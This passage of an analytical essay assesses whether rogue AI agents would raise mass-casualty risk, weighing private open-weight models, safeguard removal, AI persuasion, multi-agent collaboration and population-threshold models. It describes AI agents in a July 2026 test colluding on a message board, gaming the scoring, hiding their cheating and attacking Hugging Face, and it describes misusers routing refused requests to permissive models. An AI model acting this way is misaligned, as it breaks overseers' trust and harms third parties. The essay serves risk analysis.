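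A water utility may rely on control equipment designed to run for twenty years or more, and it can't easily switch that equipment off to update it, whereas a browser company can send a repair to most of its users within days. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that even testing an upgrade can interrupt a service people depend on. Some industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack could disrupt them. A clumsy agent could therefore do damage that it neither planned nor understood, though the damage probably wouldn't last for months.

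Faster discovery of flaws could make this worse for a while. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich, who runs Siemens Energy's industrial security business, expects many suppliers to fix only their newer products and stop supporting the old ones. His company sells equipment and security services to these operators, so it benefits if they upgrade, but his argument is plausible. If a model finds a flaw in an unsupported product, attackers can use it and the manufacturer will not fix it.

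AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A lag of a few months is long enough to update ordinary software but far too short to replace a utility's machinery. Operators of old equipment will therefore have to assume that weaker agents will eventually be able to identify flaws that remain in it.

Operators can still limit the harm without replacing all their systems. They can separate the control systems from the business network, restrict remote access, keep clean backups and train staff to run the plant by hand. These measures work against human intruders as well as AIs, and they don't depend on finding every flaw. Ukraine's engineers could not keep the attackers out in 2015, but they restored power within hours because they could still operate the switches by hand. If death rates were similar to those in past blackouts, restoring power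 within a few days would prevent most of the deaths from a successful attack. Small utilities may find manual operation hardest, since it takes trained people at every site. Sabin reports that the White House, AI companies and security organisations have recently started programmes to help operators pay for better defences.

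## What rogue agents would add for human attackers

Some people think that worrying about rogue agents is misplaced, because the threat comes from people who want to kill, and those people don't need a rogue agent. They can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it on hardware they own or rent, where no AI company can monitor them or close their account. As *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues, once somebody steals, sells or publishes a capable model, anyone who gets a copy can use its dangerous abilities. A rogue agent running on the same model would provide little knowledge that the attacker couldn't get from their own copy, and the attacker couldn't control it.

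The same point came up in a 2025 online discussion of a fictional scenario about rogue agents. One participant accepted that some rogue agents might want to support terrorists, but thought terrorists might instead use widely available models, perhaps with minor retraining, if that was easier. Another pointed out that if an AI had aims its developers didn't intend, those aims could just as easily conflict with the terrorists' aims.

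### Comparing a rogue agent with a private model

A rogue agent's marginal uplift to an attacker is the chance of success with the agent's help minus the chance with a private model alone. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 2% with a private model, and 3% with both a private model and a rogue agent. The rogue agent's marginal uplift is one percentage point. Using the chance without AI as the baseline would give two points, but one of those comes from the private model, which the attacker already had.

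Help from a rogue agent can also reduce an attacker's chance of success. If contacting the agent carried a 40% risk of arrest before the attack, that chance would fall from 3% to 1.8%, which is lower than with the private model alone.

An attacker can be dangerous even if a rogue agent would give them little marginal uplift. As open-weight models improve, attackers can get more of their help from a model they run privately, which makes them more dangerous but leaves less for a rogue agent to add.

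### Knowledge

Developers train most published models to refuse dangerous requests, so a private model is useful to an attacker only if that training is easy to undo. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

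They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in cyberattacks, with practice on hacking puzzles.

The biology version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and about as well as o3 on average in tests by an outside organisation. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cyber version improved only slightly, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI released the model after concluding that doing so might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models.

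Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the web browser, the steps an ordinary attacker could most easily copy. An attacker might not even have to retrain a model, since people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model.

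The scores are now out of date, since later open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 can carry out part of a long simulated attack without help. The finding about refusals has held up better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, reports that retraining has stripped safeguards from open-weight models and restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents. It also describes a way to make such retraining less effective by locking a model's parameters, but the method is for specialised models of genetic sequences, not general chatbots.

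Some models barely need retraining to comply with dangerous biology requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models and found that the least cautious refused fewer than 10% of such requests, while the most cautious refused almost all of them. Many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller.

Developers of open-weight models now often judge a release by what it adds to the models already available. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the company's first open-weight model as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning the company expects no material increase in the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues had warned about relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases can each pass by being only slightly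 more capable than the last, and together reach a dangerous level.

A private model already gives an attacker most of the knowledge that AI can offer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes models' help with biological information as large and saturated, but their help with carrying out a complete attack as low and uncertain. A rogue agent could add knowledge if it ran on a stolen frontier model, or if its population had kept unpublished notes from earlier attempts. Otherwise, it would have to help with something other than knowledge.

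### Planning and months of work

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows how much planning and technical work attackers can already get from an obedient model. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers for three rocket and missile programmes. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests.

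The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had deployed a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that could run offline without Claude. The members had their own hardware and expertise, so their progress doesn't show what a beginner could do.

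The report's five biological cases involved working scientists, at least some of them in state-supported research. Anthropic says their work could support biological weapons development but does not claim they intended harm. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

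Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody was openly announcing a plan to kill everybody (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Anthropic could not determine whether the research had a legitimate purpose, and it presents the cases only as evidence that scientists linked to certain states evade its controls.

When Claude refused, some of these users turned to another model. One platform that served dozens of researchers automatically sent refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. In a separate case, a Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude. These cases suggest that attackers would choose another obedient tool before looking for a rogue agent. The evidence is weak, because there may have been no rogue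 agents to find, and Anthropic can only see what people do with its own models.

An attacker also needs to coordinate a long project. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. But free software for coordinating agents in a cyberattack already exists, so an attacker doesn't need a rogue agent for this either.

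A project that lasts for months doesn't either. Renting enough processors to run a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 would cost about $4,000 a month, at $1 an hour per processor. That is a lot for one person, but much less than most laboratories cost.

A rogue agent would differ from a private model mainly if its human partner had second thoughts. The partner could turn off a private model and delete the plans, but a rogue agent could keep writing to that person or take what it had learned to someone else.

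### Money and stolen access

A private model can help an attacker commit fraud, but the fraud takes time and the attacker risks arrest before the attack begins. A population of rogue agents might already have money from years of scams. That money could matter most to someone who had the skill to carry out an attack but couldn't afford premises or equipment.

For most attackers, money would probably make less difference. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty and still killed few people. Large payments from an unknown source can also attract banks' attention, and the attacker would have to explain where the money came from.

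Criminals already sell stolen passwords and access to company networks. Anthropic reports that criminals used Claude to break into companies and that such groups often resell the access they gain. One attacker stole a key to a victim's AI account and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Rogue agents might offer similar access more cheaply or in larger quantities, but they would be competing with criminals who already sell it. They would add little for attackers unless they had access to something that criminals had been unable or unwilling to sell.

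### Persuading people to help

AI may be better than people at persuading others in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

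| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people did. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

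The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

A rogue agent on a good server could write at that speed, but one spread across cheap household devices could not.

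Most of the effect faded within months. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An agent that stayed in touch with someone for months might keep its influence, but these experiments tested only single conversations.

Giving 21 pence to charity is also very different from taking part in a killing. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, and nobody asked them to break the law or risk prison. The results are better evidence that an AI could get people to do small, apparently harmless jobs than that it could get them to kill.

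A private model could also write the messages for an attacker who wanted helpers, so the attacker wouldn't need a rogue agent to persuade them. The attacker could lie about the purpose of the work as well. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of scientists employed by the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. But they worked for a real state organisation, which is much more convincing than an unknown employer on the internet.

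### Chatbots accused of encouraging violence

There is some evidence that chatbots can push vulnerable people towards violence. On Christmas Day 2021, British police arrested a man carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone to kill the queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, which had encouraged him.

Most of the more recent cases are still allegations. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. One victim's family accuses ChatGPT of encouraging the suspect's delusions and helping him plan the attack (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI denies this and says the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into the company.

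In February 2026, eight people, six of them children, died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had flagged the attacker's account internally, but the company did not alert the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised. By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm lawsuits, including 30 new ones over this shooting, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

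In a newer case, a North Carolina man claims that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions about him and then produced a personalised plan for her to kill him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. OpenAI has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts this as the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years, although the husband survived.

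These cases can't show how often chatbots cause violence, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week and many of them will become violent for other reasons. The cases do suggest that a chatbot can reinforce a dangerous idea without having any aim of its own. In all of them, the person was already using the chatbot, and even the deadliest attack killed far fewer than a thousand people.

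### Making the first approach

A rogue agent could approach people first, whereas a private model helps only someone who has already decided to use it. The agent could look for people who were angry or isolated but had no plan, talk to them for months, and offer practical help once they became interested. It might also introduce people who each had part of what an attack required, such as one with training and another with premises.

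A rogue agent could add most by recruiting attackers. Without it, there might have been no attempt at all, and so no attacker who could have used a private model instead. But human extremists already recruit online, and they could use private agents to contact many more people. So a rogue agent would make a difference only with people whom human recruiters would have missed or failed to persuade.

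The people a rogue agent contacted would have good reasons to be suspicious. Undercover police officers often pose as accomplices, and a stranger who offers help with a mass killing looks very much like an undercover officer. Police could also run AI agents that pretended to be rogue. Each resulting arrest would make potential recruits less likely to trust a real rogue agent.

A recruit would also have to rely on a partner whose motives were unclear. The agent might pursue its own income, make serious mistakes or disappear if somebody deleted its server. If investigators seized a copy, its records could identify everyone it had contacted. A private model running offline carries much less of this risk, so a cautious attacker would probably prefer one.

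Each person the agent approached might also report it. If it contacted a million people and one in a thousand reported it, the police would receive a thousand reports. It could contact fewer people and choose them more carefully, but it would then lose some of the advantage of holding so many conversations at once. Online platforms also require users to verify their identity in some cases, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect this to become more common as AI grows more capable.

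These objections apply most strongly to careful, skilled people. Someone who is delusional or desperate may not ask who is writing to them, and so may be easier to recruit, but is also less likely to complete a difficult project in secret.

### How few people try

Very few people attempt mass killing. The University of Maryland's database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by non-state groups records an average of about eight attacks and attempts a year worldwide, and most of those attackers were not trying to kill a thousand people. Non-state attacks that have killed that many, such as those of 11 September 2001, are rare and have usually required an organisation.

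Righetti's model of biological attacks gives an idea of how small the numbers might be. Multiplying his central estimates of the number of people in each group by the share who would try gives the following results for the present:

| Group | Attempts a year | Attempts a year by people able to make a known virus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 0.6 | 0.006 |
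| Everyone else | 2 | 0.002 |
| Total | about 2.6 | 0.017 |

By these estimates, fewer than three people in the world try to start an epidemic each year, and most cannot do the laboratory work. A competent attempt happens about once every 60 years.

If AI doubled the ability of everyone who already tries, there would be 0.017 more competent attempts a year. In the model, a laboratory biologist has a 20% chance of being able to make the virus, so if rogue agents instead persuaded one more biologist a year to try, there would be 0.2 more competent attempts, about 12 times the increase from doubling everyone's ability. An additional recruit without scientific training would add only 0.001, so the effect depends heavily on whom the agents could persuade.

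The difference is so large because many people have the skills, but extremely few of them want to kill. Even a very small rise in the share of laboratory biologists who try would have a large effect.

The figures are rough, and experts disagree widely about several of them. Someone an agent talked into an attack might also give up sooner than someone who decided on it independently. Biologists with secure careers may be among the hardest people to persuade and the most likely to recognise what an agent was asking them to do.

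It is also unclear why so few people try. Some who don't try may want to kill on a large scale but think they would fail. A private model could encourage them by making an attack look possible, without a rogue agent. If most people don't try because they have no wish to kill, an agent would have to change their values, which is much harder than giving them technical help. No published experiment has tested whether an AI can make people want to kill, and researchers could hardly run one ethically.

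## Whether many weak agents can match one strong agent

If rogue agents can't persuade a skilled person to help, thousands of them could still work together on one long project that none could finish alone. This is different from making many separate attacks and hoping that one succeeds. How well the collaboration works depends mostly on whether the agents can tell when they have done part of the work correctly.

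### The half-life model

METR rates agents by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. To do 120 hours of work as ten 12-hour tasks in a row, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would need to succeed at all ten.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the task would take a human. Its horizon *h*, the length of task it completes half the time, then works like a half-life, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%.

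The model fitted METR's early results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, the model predicts that Claude would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps in which failing any one step fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

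Suppose an agent with a 12-hour horizon attempts a 120-hour project, about three working weeks for a person. Its chance of success is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. If 1,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 62%. A single agent would need a horizon of about 175 hours to have the same chance, so in this case the 1,000 weaker agents match one much stronger agent.

A single agent would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance (2^(−40)) of completing a 480-hour project, which is about twelve working weeks. Even with a million copies, the chance that any of them succeeds is only about one in a million. In this model, doubling the number of copies adds just 12 hours to the length of project they can complete at given odds, while doubling the agent's horizon doubles that length.

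### Splitting the work into stages

Suppose instead that the agents can divide the 480 hours into 40 stages of 12 hours, check each result, and repeat any stage that failed. Each attempt at a stage succeeds half the time, so a stage takes two attempts on average and the whole project takes 80. With 100 attempts, the agents have about a 98% chance of finishing.

| Stages in a 480-hour project | Length of each stage | Chance that one attempt at a stage succeeds | Average attempts for the whole project |
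| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 480 hours | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 4 | 120 hours | 1 in 1,024 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 48 hours | 1 in 16 | 160 |
| 40 | 12 hours | 1 in 2 | 80 |

One agent could make all eighty attempts, and extra agents would mainly save time. The improvement comes from checking each stage, because a mistake then means repeating one stage instead of the entire project.

The check has to be very reliable, though. If it wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, about one accepted result in 11 will be wrong, and the chance that all 40 stages are right will be about 2%. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, that chance rises to 67%.

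Checking a stage also has to take little time or effort, and agents have to be able to repeat a stage that fails. Much software work meets these conditions. Tests give a clear pass or fail, and an agent that breaks something can restore an earlier version and start again within minutes. Attempts to enter a computer network also give quick feedback, although a defender who notices a failed attempt may make the next one harder.

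Laboratory work rarely meets all three conditions. A check may take days, use up materials and need trained staff, and some mistakes go unnoticed until much later. Ginkgo's work with GPT-5 was an exception because the company's machines and staff provided reliable measurements. A rogue agent might have to rely on reports from hired workers, who could be mistaken or lie.

A plan for a secret attack is even harder to check, because a full rehearsal could expose it. Agents could simulate parts of the plan, but they would not know how closely the simulation matched reality. They could learn whether a supplier would report a suspicious order only by placing one, and if the supplier reported it, they could not try that stage again. Having many agents should therefore help a rogue population much more with hacking and fraud than with making or using a weapon.

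METR's tests may overstate what agents can do on such projects. Ord notes that a computer could score every task and that none involved other agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind his model, reports that agents seemed to struggle without clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information. Models have improved greatly since then, but this does not make hidden laboratory errors visible.

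### Problems with the half-life model

Ord no longer believes that the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton modeled the chance of success as 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*), where a *k* below 1 means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

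This makes a huge difference to long projects. METR itself uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than Hamilton's. All three give an agent with a 12-hour horizon a 50% chance at 12 hours, but they diverge widely after that:

| Curve | 120-hour project | 480-hour project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| Hamilton's curve, with *k* = 0.6 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 570 |
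| Log-logistic, with an 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon | 1 in 11 | 1 in 41 |

If each attempt at the 480-hour project had a 1 in 570 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one success, with no checks along the way. The claim that no number of copies could help therefore depends on an assumption its author has given up. The other two curves are not much more reliable, because METR's tasks are far shorter than 480 hours and Ord says the data can't show which curve is right for very long tasks.

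But these curves show average success over many tasks, so they can mislead readers about how much retrying a single task helps. Suppose an agent always completes one of 570 different 480-hour projects and always fails the other 569. Its average success rate is 1 in 570, but trying the same project a thousand times would not improve its chance of completing it.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR data on cases in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. In 83% of these cases, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. This suggests that copies of one model often fail for the same reasons, so the 62% figure for a thousand copies is probably too high.

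Zhao also argues that the fall in failure rates that convinced Ord may not be real. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, their average can show a falling failure rate even when the rate within every task is constant or rising. Zhao found no evidence of a fall in METR's repeated runs. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, but the basic point about averages is well established in statistics.

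### Repeated attempts and teams

Experiments with repeated attempts suggest that checking answers matters. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that a weaker model given many attempts at software repairs could solve more of them than stronger models did in one attempt, when automatic tests picked out the correct repairs. Where no such tests existed, more attempts still produced correct answers to more problems, but the methods for choosing the best answer stopped improving as the number of attempts grew.

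Agents that work as a team can do more than repeat one another's attempts. They can divide a task, share what they learn and correct mistakes, but all of this takes time and messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. The results varied enormously:

- On a financial analysis task that divided easily into parts, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent.
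- On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%.
- Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent already scored above about 45%.
- When agents worked independently, errors multiplied 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the results.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member of a larger team had less. Additional rogue agents might bring their own computers, in which case this comparison understates what they could do. It still shows that teams can do badly on plans whose steps must happen in order, as is true of most physical plans.

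*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently failed to improve when researchers added agents, although the 45% figure might suggest that weak models gain the most from teamwork. Models with about 70 billion parameters improved at first, but their scores on reasoning questions fell sharply once the group grew too large. A model apparently has to be fairly competent before adding agents helps. These were older models answering test questions, so small models released since then may be competent enough to benefit.

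In the largest team experiment, from Microsoft Research, Zhan, Song and colleagues (*Agensh*, 2026) asked groups of agents to rebuild large programs from scratch in six hours, without internet access. No agent was in charge. Each announced which part it would work on, tested its work, merged it into a shared version and posted notes for the others.

On five very difficult programs, the average share of tests that the rebuilt software passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. Zhan and colleagues took one of these programs, a document converter, further:

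| Agents | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% |

A group of agents can therefore outperform a single member, but each further gain requires many more agents than the last. The final step added 896 agents and gained about four percentage points. The six-hour limit also favours large groups, since a lone agent might have caught up given several weeks. A rogue population that lasted for years would have less need for speed.

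The conditions were close to ideal because the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, and could test their work as they went. Even so, the largest group was far from finished. A weapon with 45% of its details wrong probably wouldn't work, even though software that passes 55% of its tests may be useful.

### Agents with different skills

A group of weak agents might gain more by combining different abilities than by adding copies of the same agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. For example, one agent might find documents, another extract the figures, and a third write code to analyse them. Together they could produce a financial report that none could produce alone.

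Human organisations work this way, and Tomašev and colleagues think AI agents might coordinate more easily. They can exchange information quickly, and copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims. The patchwork could include people who do narrow or physical jobs without setting the goals.

Tomašev and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis but do not test it. They mainly consider a future economy full of specialised agents, whereas a rogue population might consist of copies of one or two open-weight models. Such copies could have different tools, notes and accounts, but they would share most gaps in ability, so a hundred copies of an agent that can't recognise a failed experiment could not replace a laboratory team. To get the benefits of a patchwork, the population would have to add different models, buy services from specialised agents or recruit skilled people.

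### A population threshold

Collaboration might also affect whether a population of rogue agents survives. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a model that ecologists use for animals that do better in groups. In each round, agents try to obtain computers to run more agents on, while defenders shut down some of the existing agents.

In each round, a population of *N* agents makes an attempt that succeeds with probability *p*. A success adds *κ* new agents per existing agent, and a fraction *μ* of the agents is lost every round. The expected change per round is *N*(*κp* − *μ*), so the population is expected to grow only if *p* is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

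If the agents work separately, *p* depends on how capable each one is, and the size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows. If they work together, Crawley and Tanaka assume that *p* rises with *N*:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of *N*₀ agents, and *β* measures how much collaboration helps. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and *β* is 0.035. The threshold is then about 463 agents. A smaller population shrinks and a larger one keeps growing, even though the individual agents are equally capable.

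The number 463 is only an illustration. Crawley and Tanaka estimated *β* from OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a hacking benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, each based on three data points. With the rest of the example unchanged, that range would put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800 agents. They call the model a "toy theory" and don't claim that any real population is near a threshold.

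Several of the model's assumptions favour growth. It assumes that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, and that the agents never run out of computers to take over. It also assumes that more work always removes some of the remaining chance of failure, so no obstacle can stop every copy. In a version where coordination becomes a bottleneck, the agents may never reach the level needed for growth, however many there are. In another version, where crowding makes the agents less effective, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

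The model describes population growth, but its formula for *p* also gives a rough idea of how a group of agents might do on one difficult task. With the example's values, increasing the group from 16 agents to a million would raise the chance of success from 10% to only about 39%.

If the agents could spread only when enough of them worked together, defenders would not have to find every copy, because a single survivor could not restart the spread. They could reduce the population below that threshold, and ordinary losses would then eliminate the remaining copies. This would not work on agents that were each capable enough to spread alone.

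### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself without anyone intending it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on OpenAI's internal systems.

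OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

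The agents divided up the work much as a human organisation would. The agent that started the board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget before its own ran out, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor gave out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of theirs to other agents. Agents also made rules about who could use or stop shared tools, but they still sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the group useful information.

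Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. This is the best real-world evidence that using more agents can add ability as well as speed. However, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that those agents may have exaggerated how impressive or well coordinated the group was.

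The incident also shows how much coordination among agents depends on being able to check results. One agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack because they could see for themselves that the method worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period joined in.

The agents did much worse when they couldn't test their beliefs. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a general way to produce the answers the test required. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they put enormous effort into disguising what they had done. More than a thousand agents could share information quickly, but they had no easy way to check this belief.

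OpenAI could still stop these agents, so they were not a rogue population. Their activity had fallen sharply by 13 July, after many of their runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. A rogue population would have to find its own computing power to keep a project like this going.

The agents were also capable. About 95% used an unreleased OpenAI research model that was unusually persistent, and most of the others used GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to follow a long, confusing conversation while doing difficult technical work, and many of their records ran to millions of tokens. GLM-5.2, by comparison, stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Agents on cheap household devices would also be too slow for work on this scale.

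Weaker models may soon gain this ability, because developers now train models specifically for teamwork. Zhan and colleagues cite Kimi's Agent Swarm, in which a model learns to divide a task among other agents. Kimi K3, a model from the same family, is already open-weight. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a thousand open-weight agents could organise themselves as OpenAI's did, or could together finish a project that none of them could finish alone.

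## Whether many unlikely attempts add up to a likely catastrophe

Rogue agents that can't combine their efforts on one long project could still make many separate attacks. A population that lasted for years could keep trying, so even a kind of attack that almost always fails might eventually succeed.

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

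1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Attempts are independent if knowing how some of them ended would not help anyone predict how the others will end.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 50% after about 0.7 ÷ *p* attempts. That is roughly 690 attempts if *p* is 0.1% and 69,000 if it is 0.001%. Nobody has measured *p* for a rogue agent, and the result depends heavily on the value assumed. With a thousand attempts, the chance of a catastrophe is about 63% at the higher value and 1% at the lower.

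### Past terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this kind of reasoning to real attacks to test whether those of 11 September 2001 were deadly enough to count as a freak event.

Researchers used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They removed the 2001 attack on New York, fitted several curves to the death tolls of the larger attacks that remained, and extended the curves to 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York. On one of these curves, a power law, attacks become about 25 times rarer each time the minimum death toll rises tenfold.

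Depending on the curve, each deadly attack had a 0.0009% to 0.0035% chance of being that large, and the chance of at least one such attack over the whole period was 11% to 35%. The formula gives a similar result. With a 0.0027% chance per attack, the chance of at least one in 13,274 attacks is about 30%.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack that large between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 4–12% if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% if there were about 2,000, and 64–94% if there were 10,000. No attack that large appears to have happened in those years, but one decade is a weak test of the forecast.

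The journal published several replies, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. The main objection was that terrorist attacks are not independent. Mohler (2013) pointed out that they come in clusters lasting weeks or months, partly because one attack makes others more likely. He also found that the result depended heavily on how well the curve fitted the deadliest attacks. For attacks with explosives, the original method gave a 37% chance of one as large as the attack on New York. When Mohler fitted the 43 deadliest of these attacks separately, the chance fell to about 4%.

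Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In two of six tests, ranges that should have contained that answer 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. White (2013) added that different kinds of attack may have different causes, in which case many small attacks may be a poor guide to the rare enormous ones.

The study is still good evidence that very unlikely outcomes can add up over thousands of attempts. It doesn't give a value of *p* for rogue agents, because its data include only attacks that killed someone.

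### Models of the end of civilisation

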